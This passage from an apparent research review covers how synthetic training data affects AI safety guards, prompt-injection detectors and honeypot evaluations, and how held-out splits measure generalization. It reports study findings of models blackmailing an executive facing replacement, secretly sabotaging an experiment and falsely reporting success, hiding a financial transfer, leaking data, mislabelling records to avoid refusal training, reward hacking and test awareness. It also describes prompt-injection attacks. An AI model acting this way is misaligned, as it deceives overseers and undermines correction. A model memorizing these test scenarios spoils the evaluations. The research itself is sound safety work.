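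The 6.6-point gain on R-Judge is larger than chance would explain, and it shows that the records teach something useful outside the engine. But a guard can learn artifacts along with useful patterns. Detecting the artifacts would require comparing that gain with the tuned model's gain on April's safe-or-unsafe task, and the paper reports only the model's scores for diagnosing unsafe records. Those scores rose steeply. For example, the model correctly named the source of the risk in 32.2% of cases, up from 6.6%. Much of that increase could come from learning the taxonomy's categories, which R-Judge doesn't use.

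There is better evidence that synthetic records can teach a guard to handle R-Judge. In *TRACE*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B as a baseline for their own guard, apparently training and testing on separate parts of each benchmark. The baseline scored 88.5% on R-Judge. AgentDoG, which has the same base model but was trained on generated records, scored 91.8% in its developers' tests. The test items and prompts differ, so the 3-point lead means little, but the synthetic data evidently worked about as well as R-Judge's own. Koh and colleagues used a similar comparison to measure how much performance drops when a source is unfamiliar, and here it seems to drop hardly at all.

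TRACE's own results are all in-distribution, if that reading of its splits is right. It beat ordinary fine-tuning by 0.8 to 14.6 points across three benchmarks and four base models. Those figures are good evidence about its architecture, but little evidence of how it would do on records from a source it had not trained on.

### AgentDoG 1.5

*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the same laboratory, describes guards in four sizes trained on about 1,000 records. The team built on the earlier engines, had GPT-5.4 write an explanation for each record, and kept the records whose training signal best matched a set of target judgments. Both tests in the table are from the same paper, and ATBench is the April version.

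| Guard | ATBench | Gain | R-Judge | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 48.6 → 60.3 | 11.7 | 33.7 → 75.7 | 42.0 |
| 2B | 59.1 → 69.0 | 9.9 | 54.1 → 71.5 | 17.4 |
| 4B | 45.9 → 72.4 | 26.5 | 81.0 → 92.2 | 11.2 |
| 8B | 45.3 → 70.9 | 25.6 | 53.7 → 75.5 | 21.8 |

The two larger guards gained more on the laboratory's own test than on R-Judge, while the reverse was true for the two smaller ones. Optimism ranges from +15.3 points for the 4B model to −30.3 for the smallest.

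The negative figure reflects the base model's low score more than it reflects generalization. The base model's accuracy of 33.7% on a yes-or-no question is well below what guessing would give. The team left the untrained 0.8B and 2B models out of another comparison because too few of their answers were in a valid format, and the same problem may have lowered their scores here. If so, training raised the R-Judge score partly by teaching the model to answer in the right format. A measured safety gain is unreliable if the base score is unreliable, so for very small models it may be better to report accuracy among valid answers separately.

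The score ceiling matters more for the 4B model, which could gain at most 19 points on R-Judge. It removed 59% of its errors there, compared with 49% on ATBench, so its results show no optimism when measured by the share of errors removed.

If a team chose between versions of a model using its own test, it could pick one that does no better on other tests. The 4B-U variant of the 4B model, which learned the verdict and the diagnosis together, scored 78.4% on ATBench, the developers' own test, 6 points more than the standard version. On R-Judge, an outside test, it scored 90.4%, which is 1.8 points less than the standard version, a drop small enough to be noise.

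### Guards retested by other teams

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) retested AgentDoG and its base model alongside their own guard, also called StepGuard, which uses the same base. Some of them also developed AgentDoG, and their scores for it are within about 3 points of the earlier ones on the two tests in common. StepGuard's training data comes from StepGen, which samples tools and risk types in the same way as ATBench, so ATBench is the test closest to that data. The table shows accuracy.

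| Test | Untrained Qwen3-4B | AgentDoG | StepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 57.0 | 61.9 | 71.2 |
| R-Judge | 70.0 | 88.7 | 89.2 |
| ASSE-Security | 84.6 | 71.7 | 88.6 |
| TS-Bench-Dojo | 86.6 | 53.7 | 95.7 |
| TS-Bench-Harm | 72.1 | 51.2 | 73.8 |

AgentDoG scored 12.9 points lower than the model it was made from on ASSE-Security, although it had gained 19.5 points on ASSE-Safety, which has the same authors. Its low scores on the two TS-Bench tests are less surprising, because those tests involve judging a single proposed action, which is not the task AgentDoG was trained for.

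False alarms are again the likely cause. In a separate analysis, Zheng and colleagues found that AgentDoG caught 98.8% of unsafe examples but cleared only 26.5% of safe ones. The base model it was trained from caught 22.2% and cleared 98.9%. Whether training improved the model depends on the mix of safe and unsafe records in the test. AgentDoG could score very well on a test full of blatant attacks and still be unusable in an office where nearly every action is harmless.

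StepGen first writes an unsafe run, then goes back to the moment just before the dangerous action and writes two safe continuations, one where the agent refuses and one where it continues the task safely. All three runs are identical up to that moment, so nothing before it can reveal the label. StepGen also writes a harmless job that uses the same tools, so that a guard can't treat a sensitive tool as a sign of danger. Adding these harmless jobs raised F1 on TS-Bench-Harm from 69.2 to 75.2.

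StepGuard scored higher than its base model on all five tests. It gained more on R-Judge (19.2 points) than on ATBench (14.2), although ATBench is closer to its training data. The gains on ASSE-Security and TS-Bench-Harm were only 4.0 and 1.7 points. Zheng and colleagues also used StepGuard to block the actions of a working agent on AgentHarm. The agent's score for malicious behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but it also completed fewer harmless tasks (52.8%, down from 70.9%).

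Safiron is a guard trained on data from the AuraGen pipeline, which writes a harmless plan and then inserts a risk. Safiron judges plans before the agent acts, but it was tested here on completed records. It scored 63.2% on ATBench, 53.5% on R-Judge and 52.6% on ASSE-Security, the last two barely better than guessing. This is weak evidence of overfitting to AuraGen, because plans and completed records are different inputs, and the comparison has no score for the base model before Safiron's training. Safiron's developers also made Pre-Exec Bench, which uses plans, but a high score there would show only that Safiron does its own task well on its developers' test.

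### RePolicy

*RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same Qwen3-4B base on more than 20,000 synthetic records. The resulting guard picks the relevant rules from a library of safety policies before it judges a record. To discourage shortcuts, the team shuffled the policies, changed their identifiers and added decoys during training. On six benchmarks by other teams, average F1 rose from 58.5 to 88.2, with gains on all six.

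RePolicy scored 99.2 on AgentHazard, but that benchmark has no safe records, so a guard that flagged every record would score 100. The ATBench scores also differ widely from those reported by Li and colleagues. GPT-5.4 has an F1 of 96.8 in one paper and 76.7 in the other, so guards' ATBench scores cannot be compared across the two papers.

Within their own setup, though, Jiang and colleagues compared both generations of AgentDoG. The newer one had a higher F1 on ATBench, its developers' own benchmark (91.3 compared with 87.9), but a lower one on R-Judge (71.0 compared with 80.2). Its developers had reported the same R-Judge F1 for both. The newer one was also worse on ASSEBench and AgentHazard and better on the remaining two benchmarks. Its average across all six was 2 points lower, a decline that testing on ATBench alone would have missed.

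RePolicy trained its guard with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the guard's success at picking the right policy on its own pipeline's records rose from about 94.4% to 98.5%. Its F1 improved slightly on five of the six outside benchmarks but fell from 72.2 to 62.8 on the sixth, OpenAgentSafety, where the records come from agents using real browsers, shells and file systems. That set has only 289 records, and neither version of the guard was much use on it, since flagging every record would have scored 79.1. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the better checkpoint may depend on where the guard will be used.

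## Does training on scenarios like the test hide misbehaviour elsewhere?

A developer whose agent fails a published safety test can have a language model write thousands of similar scenarios and train the agent on them. The agent will then probably do well on the test, but it may behave no better in situations that look different. Kutasov and colleagues tried this kind of training at Anthropic and compared it with training on conversations that did not resemble the test.

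### The original test

In June 2025, Anthropic published scenarios in which a model plays Alex, an agent that reads and sends email for a fictional company. In the best-known one, the agent is instructed to serve American interests. It learns from the emails that an executive named Kyle will replace it that afternoon with a model with a more global outlook, and that Kyle is having an affair. In another scenario, a competitor asks the agent for a military contractor's confidential blueprints.

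Anthropic deliberately closed off the harmless options. The emails imply that employees have already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board can't be reached, and that Kyle's likely successors share his views. An agent trying to protect its goal has few options besides blackmail, so any problem with its motives tends to lead to that one act, which is easy to count. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 79%. None of the 16 models misbehaved in a control version with no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals.

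### Imitating the test

Kutasov and colleagues averaged results from three honeypot tests, which give an agent the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Anthropic finished pretraining the model before publishing the blackmail scenario, so the pretraining data could not have included descriptions of it.

The team then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on several sets of generated data. Some contained new honeypots with the same structure as the tests. Another contained chat conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice. In one conversation, a security architect at a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold and suggests ways to speed up approval.

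| Data used to train Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | | 22% |
| Honeypots, keeping only responses that refuse the bait | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, with responses that also reason about ethics | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice conversations | 3 million | about 1% |
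| Advice conversations without the final rewrite | | 19% |

The 15% is surprisingly high, because every training example showed an assistant refusing bait much like that in the tests. To get better responses, the team added instructions to the system prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. With these instructions, the assistant still refused the bait but was more likely to explain why the harmful act would be wrong. The team removed the instructions before training.

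Choosing examples by what the assistant did was evidently not enough. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a similar result from fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic records of tool use. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, the model's rate of leaking information rose from 4.6% to about 24%, whether or not the researchers had filtered the records. The damage was narrow, since the same models showed no scheming on other tests.

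The last row of the table shows that the advice conversations reduced misbehaviour on these three tests mainly because of the quality of the responses, not because the scenarios differed from the tests. In the full procedure, Claude drafts a response and then rewrites it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Without that rewrite, misbehaviour was 19%, close to the untrained model's 22%.

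The advice conversations weren't entirely independent of the tests either, because both covered the same risk. The generator for the conversations started from a short description of the behaviour that worried the team, a model willing to take extreme action to advance its interests. The format and the assistant's role were different from those in the tests.

The lowest figures also look somewhat better than they should. The team tried at least eight sets of added instructions, and the 3% comes from the best of them. A set chosen for its test score has usually benefited from some luck. The gap between 22% and 1% is far too large for such luck to explain, but the gap between 3% and 1% may mean little.

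### What a low score no longer shows

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a broader range of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice showed the least misaligned behaviour overall, less than either model trained on honeypots. They reported that training on imitations of the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on these held-out measures.

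They consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. For example, suppose one version of an agent misbehaves in 10% of unfamiliar dilemmas and another in 2%. At first, the first version misbehaves in 30% of honeypots and the second in 6%, so the test correctly identifies the worse agent. The developer then trains both on imitation honeypots until each misbehaves in 1% of honeypots. If their behaviour elsewhere stays the same, the first is still five times as likely as the second to misbehave in an unfamiliar dilemma, but the developer can no longer tell from the test which is worse.

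Anthropic's honeypot training hid misbehaviour only in the sense that a test which used to reveal a wider problem stopped revealing it. Nothing in the results suggests that the training made behaviour elsewhere worse.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only production models that Anthropic trained on the imitation honeypots. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but Kutasov and colleagues report that it misbehaves in situations far from its training data much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either Claude 4.6 model. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, may account for part of the low blackmail rate. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that suppressing this awareness inside Sonnet 4.5 raised the rate from 0% to about 7%.

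The comparison between released models is weaker evidence than the experiments, in which every model started from Sonnet 4. The newer released models also had better training data and new documents about Claude's constitution, so the honeypots are only one of many differences between them and the older models.

All of this evidence comes from one company, which trained the models, wrote most of the tests and ran the broader assessment. It covers one kind of behaviour, harmful acts by an agent in an ethical dilemma, and comes mostly from small and medium-sized Claude models. Another laboratory could repeat the central comparison with fairly few resources, since it needs only two training sets, the honeypot tests and a broad assessment that resembles neither set.

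### When training on the target makes sense

Kutasov and colleagues think that training directly on the problem is sensible for some narrow faults, such as susceptibility to one jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training). If a developer wants the model to resist that jailbreak and has many examples of it, the training data covers most of the cases that matter, and new examples of the same jailbreak are a fair test.

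Blackmail in the email scenario is different because Anthropic was interested mainly in how an agent behaves when its goal conflicts with its employer's wishes, not in the fictional executive's affair. If a failure in a very different setting would count as the same fault, training on one setting may remove the visible failure and leave the others.

Anthropic now keeps the honeypots out of training and uses them as tests. That preserves some of their value, but models may still learn about a public scenario in other ways. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), researchers reran the blackmail and espionage scenarios on four newer models, and all four refused the espionage request. One was Haiku 4.5, whose refusal is little evidence of its general behaviour, given how Anthropic trained it. The researchers concluded that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

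### Safety training in chat and misbehaviour with tools

An earlier Anthropic study, from November 2025, found a similar gap between tests that resemble the safety training and tests that don't. Its models had learned to reward hack, which means cheating to get a high score in training instead of doing the task, and had then begun to misbehave in other ways. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), after Anthropic gave these models safety training on chat-like prompts, misbehaviour disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests.

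A developer who ran only the chat tests would have concluded that the problem was solved. Yet training on Anthropic's advice conversations, which were also chat, nearly eliminated misbehaviour on tests where the model acts as an agent. The results may differ because the reward-hacking models had learned to misbehave during training. Kutasov and colleagues think Sonnet 4's problem was a gap in its safety training, which a modest amount of good data could fill. They explicitly do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack where training encourages it. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), training on synthetic documents did not protect models from the misalignment that follows reward hacking.

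Dubiński and colleagues deliberately reproduced the problem on a small scale. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and then asked it ordinary questions unrelated to cooking. None of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the trip was a fishing trip. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples contained insecure code and the rest were harmless chat. The model seemed safe on ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the system prompt asked for them in the form of Python code.

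These models had learned to behave badly in contexts resembling the bad part of their training data, and the harmless examples had taught them to behave well elsewhere. A test made from the harmless examples would therefore miss the problem. The same can happen if a developer adds safety training afterwards, though the effect can be small. A model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good chat gave misaligned answers to the coding prompt only 0.41% of the time.

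An easy change to the format of safety training can help. Kutasov and colleagues took training tasks in which a user makes a harmful request in chat, and added tool definitions and more varied system prompts. The assistant never needed the tools, and the users' requests stayed the same, but the model still improved faster on the honeypot tests than it did with the simple chat tasks alone.

### Documents written from test questions

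A model can also learn about good conduct from documents before it learns to act as an assistant. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a developer trains the model on selected documents. The developer can choose documents that describe AI systems behaving well, in the hope that the model will come to expect this of itself. In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by using documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems.

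OpenAI got a largely negative result with documents that other researchers had derived from a test. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers took each question in one part of a multiple-choice test and had language models write several documents about an AI in a similar situation. In some documents the AI made the aligned choice, and in others the misaligned one. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI trained one model on 230,000 of the aligned documents, another on 230,000 of the misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three models were about the size of o4-mini. They were then trained in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but got no safety training.

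The effect faded as the tests became less like the documents:

| Test | Difference between the models |
|---|---|
| Questions used to write the documents | Aligned documents best, misaligned documents worst |
| Questions based on a textbook about AI safety | Same order, smaller differences |
| Seven chat tests | Aligned and misaligned documents similar on five |
| Agentic tests | No significant difference on average |

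The agentic tests included coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, and scenarios in which it can secretly break rules. On some chat tests, both sets of documents gave better results than no documents. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment might help, whichever choice the AI in the document makes.

On blackmail, one of the two exceptions among the chat tests, the model trained on aligned documents did better than the one trained on misaligned documents. To that extent, OpenAI's result agrees with Anthropic's. But the improvement did not carry over to the agentic tests, so the blackmail scenario is a poor stand-in for agentic safety in general.

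The two companies' experiments differ in too many ways to settle whether midtraining works. OpenAI's documents showed an AI choosing between two actions, while many of Anthropic's discussed principles and character at length. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect, whereas Anthropic found that documents and safety training worked well together.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, offer a more controlled test. Their models choose crews for fictional trading voyages, and the midtraining documents describe a charter of seven rules for making the choice. The team then fine-tuned the models on examples that demonstrated only five of the rules. Models followed those five almost perfectly, with or without the documents. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air complied 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. For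 Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The documents improved compliance with the two omitted rules, but testing only the five demonstrated rules would have greatly overstated how well the models followed the charter.

In another experiment, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and making the most money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured money over the charter, and the figure fell to 13%. In chat, however, the two versions showed about the same knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about equally, so asking them about their values would not have revealed the difference in how they acted.

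### Generated training that carried over

OpenAI has also published a more encouraging result. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write conversations, each set in one of twelve fields and calling for one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness or caution about irreversible harm. They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with these conversations. The comparison model had the same amount of training, all on ordinary data.

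On held-out conversations from the same generator, the score rose from 0.406 to 0.607, or 20.1 points. The team also ran 53 tests built independently of this data, some by outside researchers and some by OpenAI. The trained model did better on 44 of them, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points. On the 16 tests that used data from real use, the average gain was 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37.

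The gains were largest on the generator's own conversations, smaller on other people's tests, and smallest in real use. The tests use different scales and leave different amounts of room for improvement, so the differences do not measure precisely how much the generator's own conversations overstate the gains. But the 20-point gain would probably not hold in real use.

Even so, the model learned more than the generator's patterns. In a stricter experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues used only health conversations for the special 5%, and the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. One of the largest gains was in avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks, where the score rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

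The conversations alone did not produce these improvements. When the team kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the chosen traits, the model showed no significant gain on any of ten representative tests. Similarly, in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the advice conversations did little until Claude rewrote the responses. In both cases, what the training rewarded or demonstrated mattered a great deal, and a developer who looks only at how varied the scenarios are could miss this.

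Some of OpenAI's improvement came with more refusals, which rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. When the team compared only cases where neither model refused, the trained model was still better on 19 of 20 tests, so refusals cannot explain the whole gain.

### New failures in new scenarios

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's original honeypot tests, and Anthropic has used the broader training methods on every production model since. Lynch and colleagues then looked for failures in other settings. They wrote simulated deployments, ran models from six developers in them, and revised the scenarios when they found something interesting. They describe four kinds of failure.

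In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that will alter a model's capacity for introspection, but the project lead decides to go ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11 of them. In one run it secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros, so that the experiment did nothing, and then reported success. Claude models also interfered but told the team.

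In another scenario, a founder who is closing a company has moved $35,000 of its money to a personal account and asks the agent to tidy up the records. Many models altered the records in ways that could hide the transfer. In a third scenario, an agent learns that its company has published a misleading safety result. When the agent cannot contact outsiders itself, it may encourage a nervous junior employee to do so. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable way to count such encouragement, so they counted only cases in which the agent itself sent confidential information outside the company.

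The last failure occurs when models grade other models. The grader reads a record in which an AI refuses an instruction on ethical grounds, and must label whether the AI complied. The correct label is "non-compliant", but the prompt warns that developers will use records with this label to train the refusal out of future models. Claude graders often gave the wrong label. When the prompt instead said that developers would use records labelled "compliant" for this training, Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The records were identical, so the stated consequence must have influenced the label.

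| Model | Interfered openly with the experiment | Altered financial records | Sent information outside | Gave the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 8 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Not reported |
| Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 62.2% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 82.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 83.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 74.4% |

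A model's result in one scenario is a poor predictor of its result in another. Sonnet 4.6 never altered the financial records, but it interfered with the experiment in more than half its runs. Opus 4.7 interfered least but had the highest rate of wrong labels.

These rates do not estimate how often the models misbehave in real use. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, including Opus 4.5, so another model may look safer only because nobody adjusted a scenario to it. Even zero misbehaviour in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

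The case studies also do not show that safety training hid these failures, because Lynch and colleagues did not test the same models before that training. The failures may be different faults from the blackmail. In the blackmail scenario the agent harms someone to protect its own goal, while in several of the newer ones it breaks rules for something it treats as morally important. Training an agent to reason about ethics might reduce this rule-breaking if it also teaches the agent to respect other people's decisions, or encourage it if the agent becomes more confident in its own judgment. A developer could find out by running the new scenarios on the experimental versions of Sonnet 4, which differ only in their training data.

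## Which held-out split tests which kind of generalization?

Developers can hold out single scenarios, a type of risk, a set of tools or a whole pipeline, and each choice supports a different conclusion. The table lists the splits from weakest to strongest.

| Split | What is new in the test | What stays shared | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | Individual scenarios | Everything else, including near-copies | The model handles this pool |
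| Near-duplicates removed | Scenarios without a close copy in training | The whole pipeline | The model did more than memorize items |
| Unseen taxonomy branch | One or more types of risk | Generating model, prompts, tools, grader | Training carries over to omitted risks, as this generator writes them |
| Unseen tools or environment | Tool names, descriptions and outputs | Risks, typical plots, generating model | The behaviour does not depend on particular tools |
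| Unseen generating model | Wording and details | Prompts, taxonomy, filters, grader | The behaviour does not depend on one model's style |
| Unseen pipeline and authors | All of the above | Perhaps public sources and common ideas of what an accident looks like | Training carries over to at least one outside source |

The order of risks, tools and generating model is only a rule of thumb, because it depends on which regularities the agent learned in training. Developers can also combine splits, for example by testing held-out risks with new tools.

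### Random items and near-duplicates

A random split can put a scenario in the training set and its paraphrase in the test set. Developers can prevent this by grouping related items and assigning each group entirely to one set. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, keeps every paraphrase or disguised version of an example on the same side of the split as the original. It also publishes checksums of the finished splits, so anyone can detect later changes.

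*Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) estimates how much near-copies inflate its own detector's score by running five-fold cross-validation twice. Each run divides the data into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. The first run assigns prompts to parts at random. The second puts prompts in the same part if they come from the same parent or if their five-character strings overlap by about 80% or more. The drop in F1 from the first run to the second estimates the inflation. If the search for related prompts finds none, the two runs are equivalent and the comparison provides no information about inflation.

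*ToolSafe* (2026) compares agent records by meaning instead of spelling. It represents each record as a vector, finds the most similar training record for each test record, and reports how many test records stay below a similarity of 0.90 or 0.80. *TAP* (2026) applies a simpler check, based on shared words, to outside benchmarks. All 100 JailbreakBench prompts closely matched a training prompt because the team had added that benchmark to the training data, so they don't count it as held-out. In StrongREJECT, 26 of 313 prompts had a close match.

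Removing test items that also appear in the training data may barely change a model's score, even if the model does badly on other benchmarks. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) examined PIGuard, a detector whose training data includes 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in emails, tables and code answers. BIPIA has a training half and a test half, each with its own attacks. For each test, Liu set the detection threshold so that 1% of harmless inputs triggered a false alarm. PIGuard caught 97.9% of attacks from both halves combined and 95.1% of those from the test half alone, none of which appeared word for word in its training data. It caught only 2.1% of attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark written by different people.

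### New risks, tools and writers

Withholding a branch of the taxonomy from training tests whether a model needs examples of each risk, but only if the branches do not overlap. Zhou and colleagues did this with pairs of risk types.

*AgentDoG*'s developers tested their guards on new tools, and *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used a similar split for agents that act. Its defence targets attackers who spread a harmful job over several innocent-looking requests. For example, a user asks for a function that returns a delete command, then for one that returns the top-level folder, and finally asks the agent to run the two together. Dai and colleagues trained the defence with examples from one tool domain and tested it on eight others, where fewer than 7% of attacks succeeded. The defence evidently does not depend on one set of tools, but this test does not show whether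 it would stop an attack constructed differently.

The format in which an attack appears can matter more than its wording. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions from another benchmark, InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. Liu placed all 62 in the tool outputs of a simulated shop. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the outputs whose instructions were in its training data and 55.8% of the rest. A split that held out attack texts but kept the format would therefore have tested only the effect of wording, which made no difference here.

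Safety researchers seldom hold out the generating model, but researchers who build detectors of machine-written text commonly do. *MD-ProTector* (2026) uses a dataset with text from 27 models in seven families. For each family, the team trains a detector without that family's text, then tests it on that text. Holding out a whole family is safer than holding out one model, because related models often produce similar text.

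A change of generator can severely reduce performance. In *WaveDetect* (2026), an ordinary text classifier did little better than guessing across eleven source models, and slightly worse than guessing on MPT, a model it had not trained on. But these detectors are built to recognize machine writing, so a new generator probably hurts them more than it would hurt a model that judges danger. *SynthSentry* (2026) left out two small generators in turn, and the score fell for one and rose for the other. Each test had only 12 human and 12 generated documents, so both changes were within the noise.

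### Tests from other authors

A test set built by other people can still resemble the training data. Hong and colleagues trained models to judge agent records on the ASSEBench benchmark and tested them on R-Judge, where ordinary fine-tuning and their own method both did well. They suggest that the two benchmarks contain similar records, which would make this close to an in-distribution test. Both benchmarks were also written with a language model and then labelled by hand, according to Wang and colleagues in *DRAFT*. When Hong and colleagues instead trained a judge on Pre-Exec Bench with ordinary fine-tuning and tested it on ASSEBench, it gave nearly every record the same verdict.

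Results on one outside test don't reliably predict results on another. Liu ranked fifteen detectors by the share of attacks they caught on each of three benchmarks. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings agree completely and near 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and only 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, although both use the outputs of agents' tools. Rankings by false alarms agreed much better, with a τ of 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks. A team may therefore need only one outside test to learn which detectors raise too many false alarms, but it needs several to learn which ones catch attacks.

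### A crossed design

A crossed design, like the one Torralba and Efros used on pictures of cars, separates how hard an outside test is from how well a model fits the generator that made its training scenarios. It has five steps.

1. Choose two generators, A and B, that differ in the parts whose influence is in question. Draw a training pool of the same size from each, set aside a test from each, and remove near-duplicates.
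2. Train one copy of the same base model on A's pool and another on B's, with the same settings. Choose the settings without looking at either test.
3. Run both models on both tests with the same grader.
4. Calculate generator fit and the difference in difficulty.
5. Repeat the training with different random seeds to see how much the results vary.

Let s(X, Y) be the score of the model trained on X and tested on Y. Then

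fit = ½ [s(A, A) − s(B, A) + s(B, B) − s(A, B)]

extra difficulty of B's test = ½ [s(A, A) + s(B, A) − s(A, B) − s(B, B)].

Here is an example with invented numbers, which give the share of scenarios handled safely:

| | Test from A | Test from B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 96% | 78% |
| Trained on B | 88% | 86% |

A developer who has only the model trained on generator A sees its score fall by 18 points on B's test. The two models average 92% on A's test and 82% on B's, so B's test is 10 points harder. On each test, the model trained on the matching generator leads by 8 points. So 10 points of the fall come from difficulty and 8 from the model's fit to its training generator. With 1,000 items in each test, the sampling error on the fit is about 2 points either way, not counting differences between training runs.

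The second model scores 2 points higher on A's test than on its own test, but only because A's test is easier. Taken alone, this gap would look like perfect generalization. If one training pool is better overall, it raises both scores in its row equally, so its advantage cancels out in both formulas.

*AgentEvolver* (2025) provides a real example, though it measures ability rather than safety. It trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B on synthetic tasks for AppWorld, a benchmark set in simulated apps, and another on synthetic tasks for BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls. It then tested both versions on both benchmarks.

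| | AppWorld | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.8 | 29.8 |
| Trained for AppWorld | 23.2 | 36.1 |
| Trained for BFCL | 1.2 | 49.0 |

The version trained for AppWorld scored higher on BFCL than on AppWorld. By the formulas above, AppWorld is about 30 points harder, and training for the matching benchmark is worth about 17 points. Training for AppWorld added 6.3 points on BFCL, but training for BFCL added nothing on AppWorld, so a developer would have to run both transfers to see that the benefit carried over in only one direction.

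Published scores sometimes show two detectors ranking in opposite order on two benchmarks, even when no one planned such a test. PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks on BIPIA and 2.1% on AgentDojo, while Horizon-Labs caught 37.7% and 82.2%. Horizon-Labs's training data contained none of the attacks from either benchmark, but it did contain agent-style inputs like those in AgentDojo. A difference in difficulty between the benchmarks cannot by itself explain the scores, because the ranking reverses. The detectors also differ in design, so the reversal does not measure the effect of training data alone.

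A crossed design detects fit only to features that generators A and B do not share. If both generators use the same taxonomy and similar prompts, the measured fit could be close to zero even though their scenarios are far from real use.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

The clearest measurement of how much a weak split can overstate results comes from prompt classifiers, not agents. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 public datasets, totaling about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, instructions planted in emails or tool outputs, attempts to extract a password, and ordinary emails and questions. For each prompt, Fomin recorded a language model's internal activity at the end of the user's message. A linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of that activity, then estimated whether the prompt was malicious.

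Fomin first scored the probes with five-fold cross-validation, so every dataset appeared in both training and test. Leave-one-dataset-out testing has one round per dataset, in which the probe trains on all the others and is scored on that one. Two datasets used the same password game, so Fomin merged them, which left 17 rounds.

The score is AUC, the area under the curve that plots attacks caught against false alarms at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

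| Model whose activity the probe reads | Cross-validation | Dataset left out | Reported gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The two AUCs in the last row actually differ by 16.9 points. The Llama probe ranked 0.4% of pairs wrongly in cross-validation and 8.8% on datasets it wasn't trained on. It scored an AUC of 0.997 on the official test sets that came with some of the datasets, but the prompts in those sets came from the same sources as the training data, so the sets were less independent than they looked.

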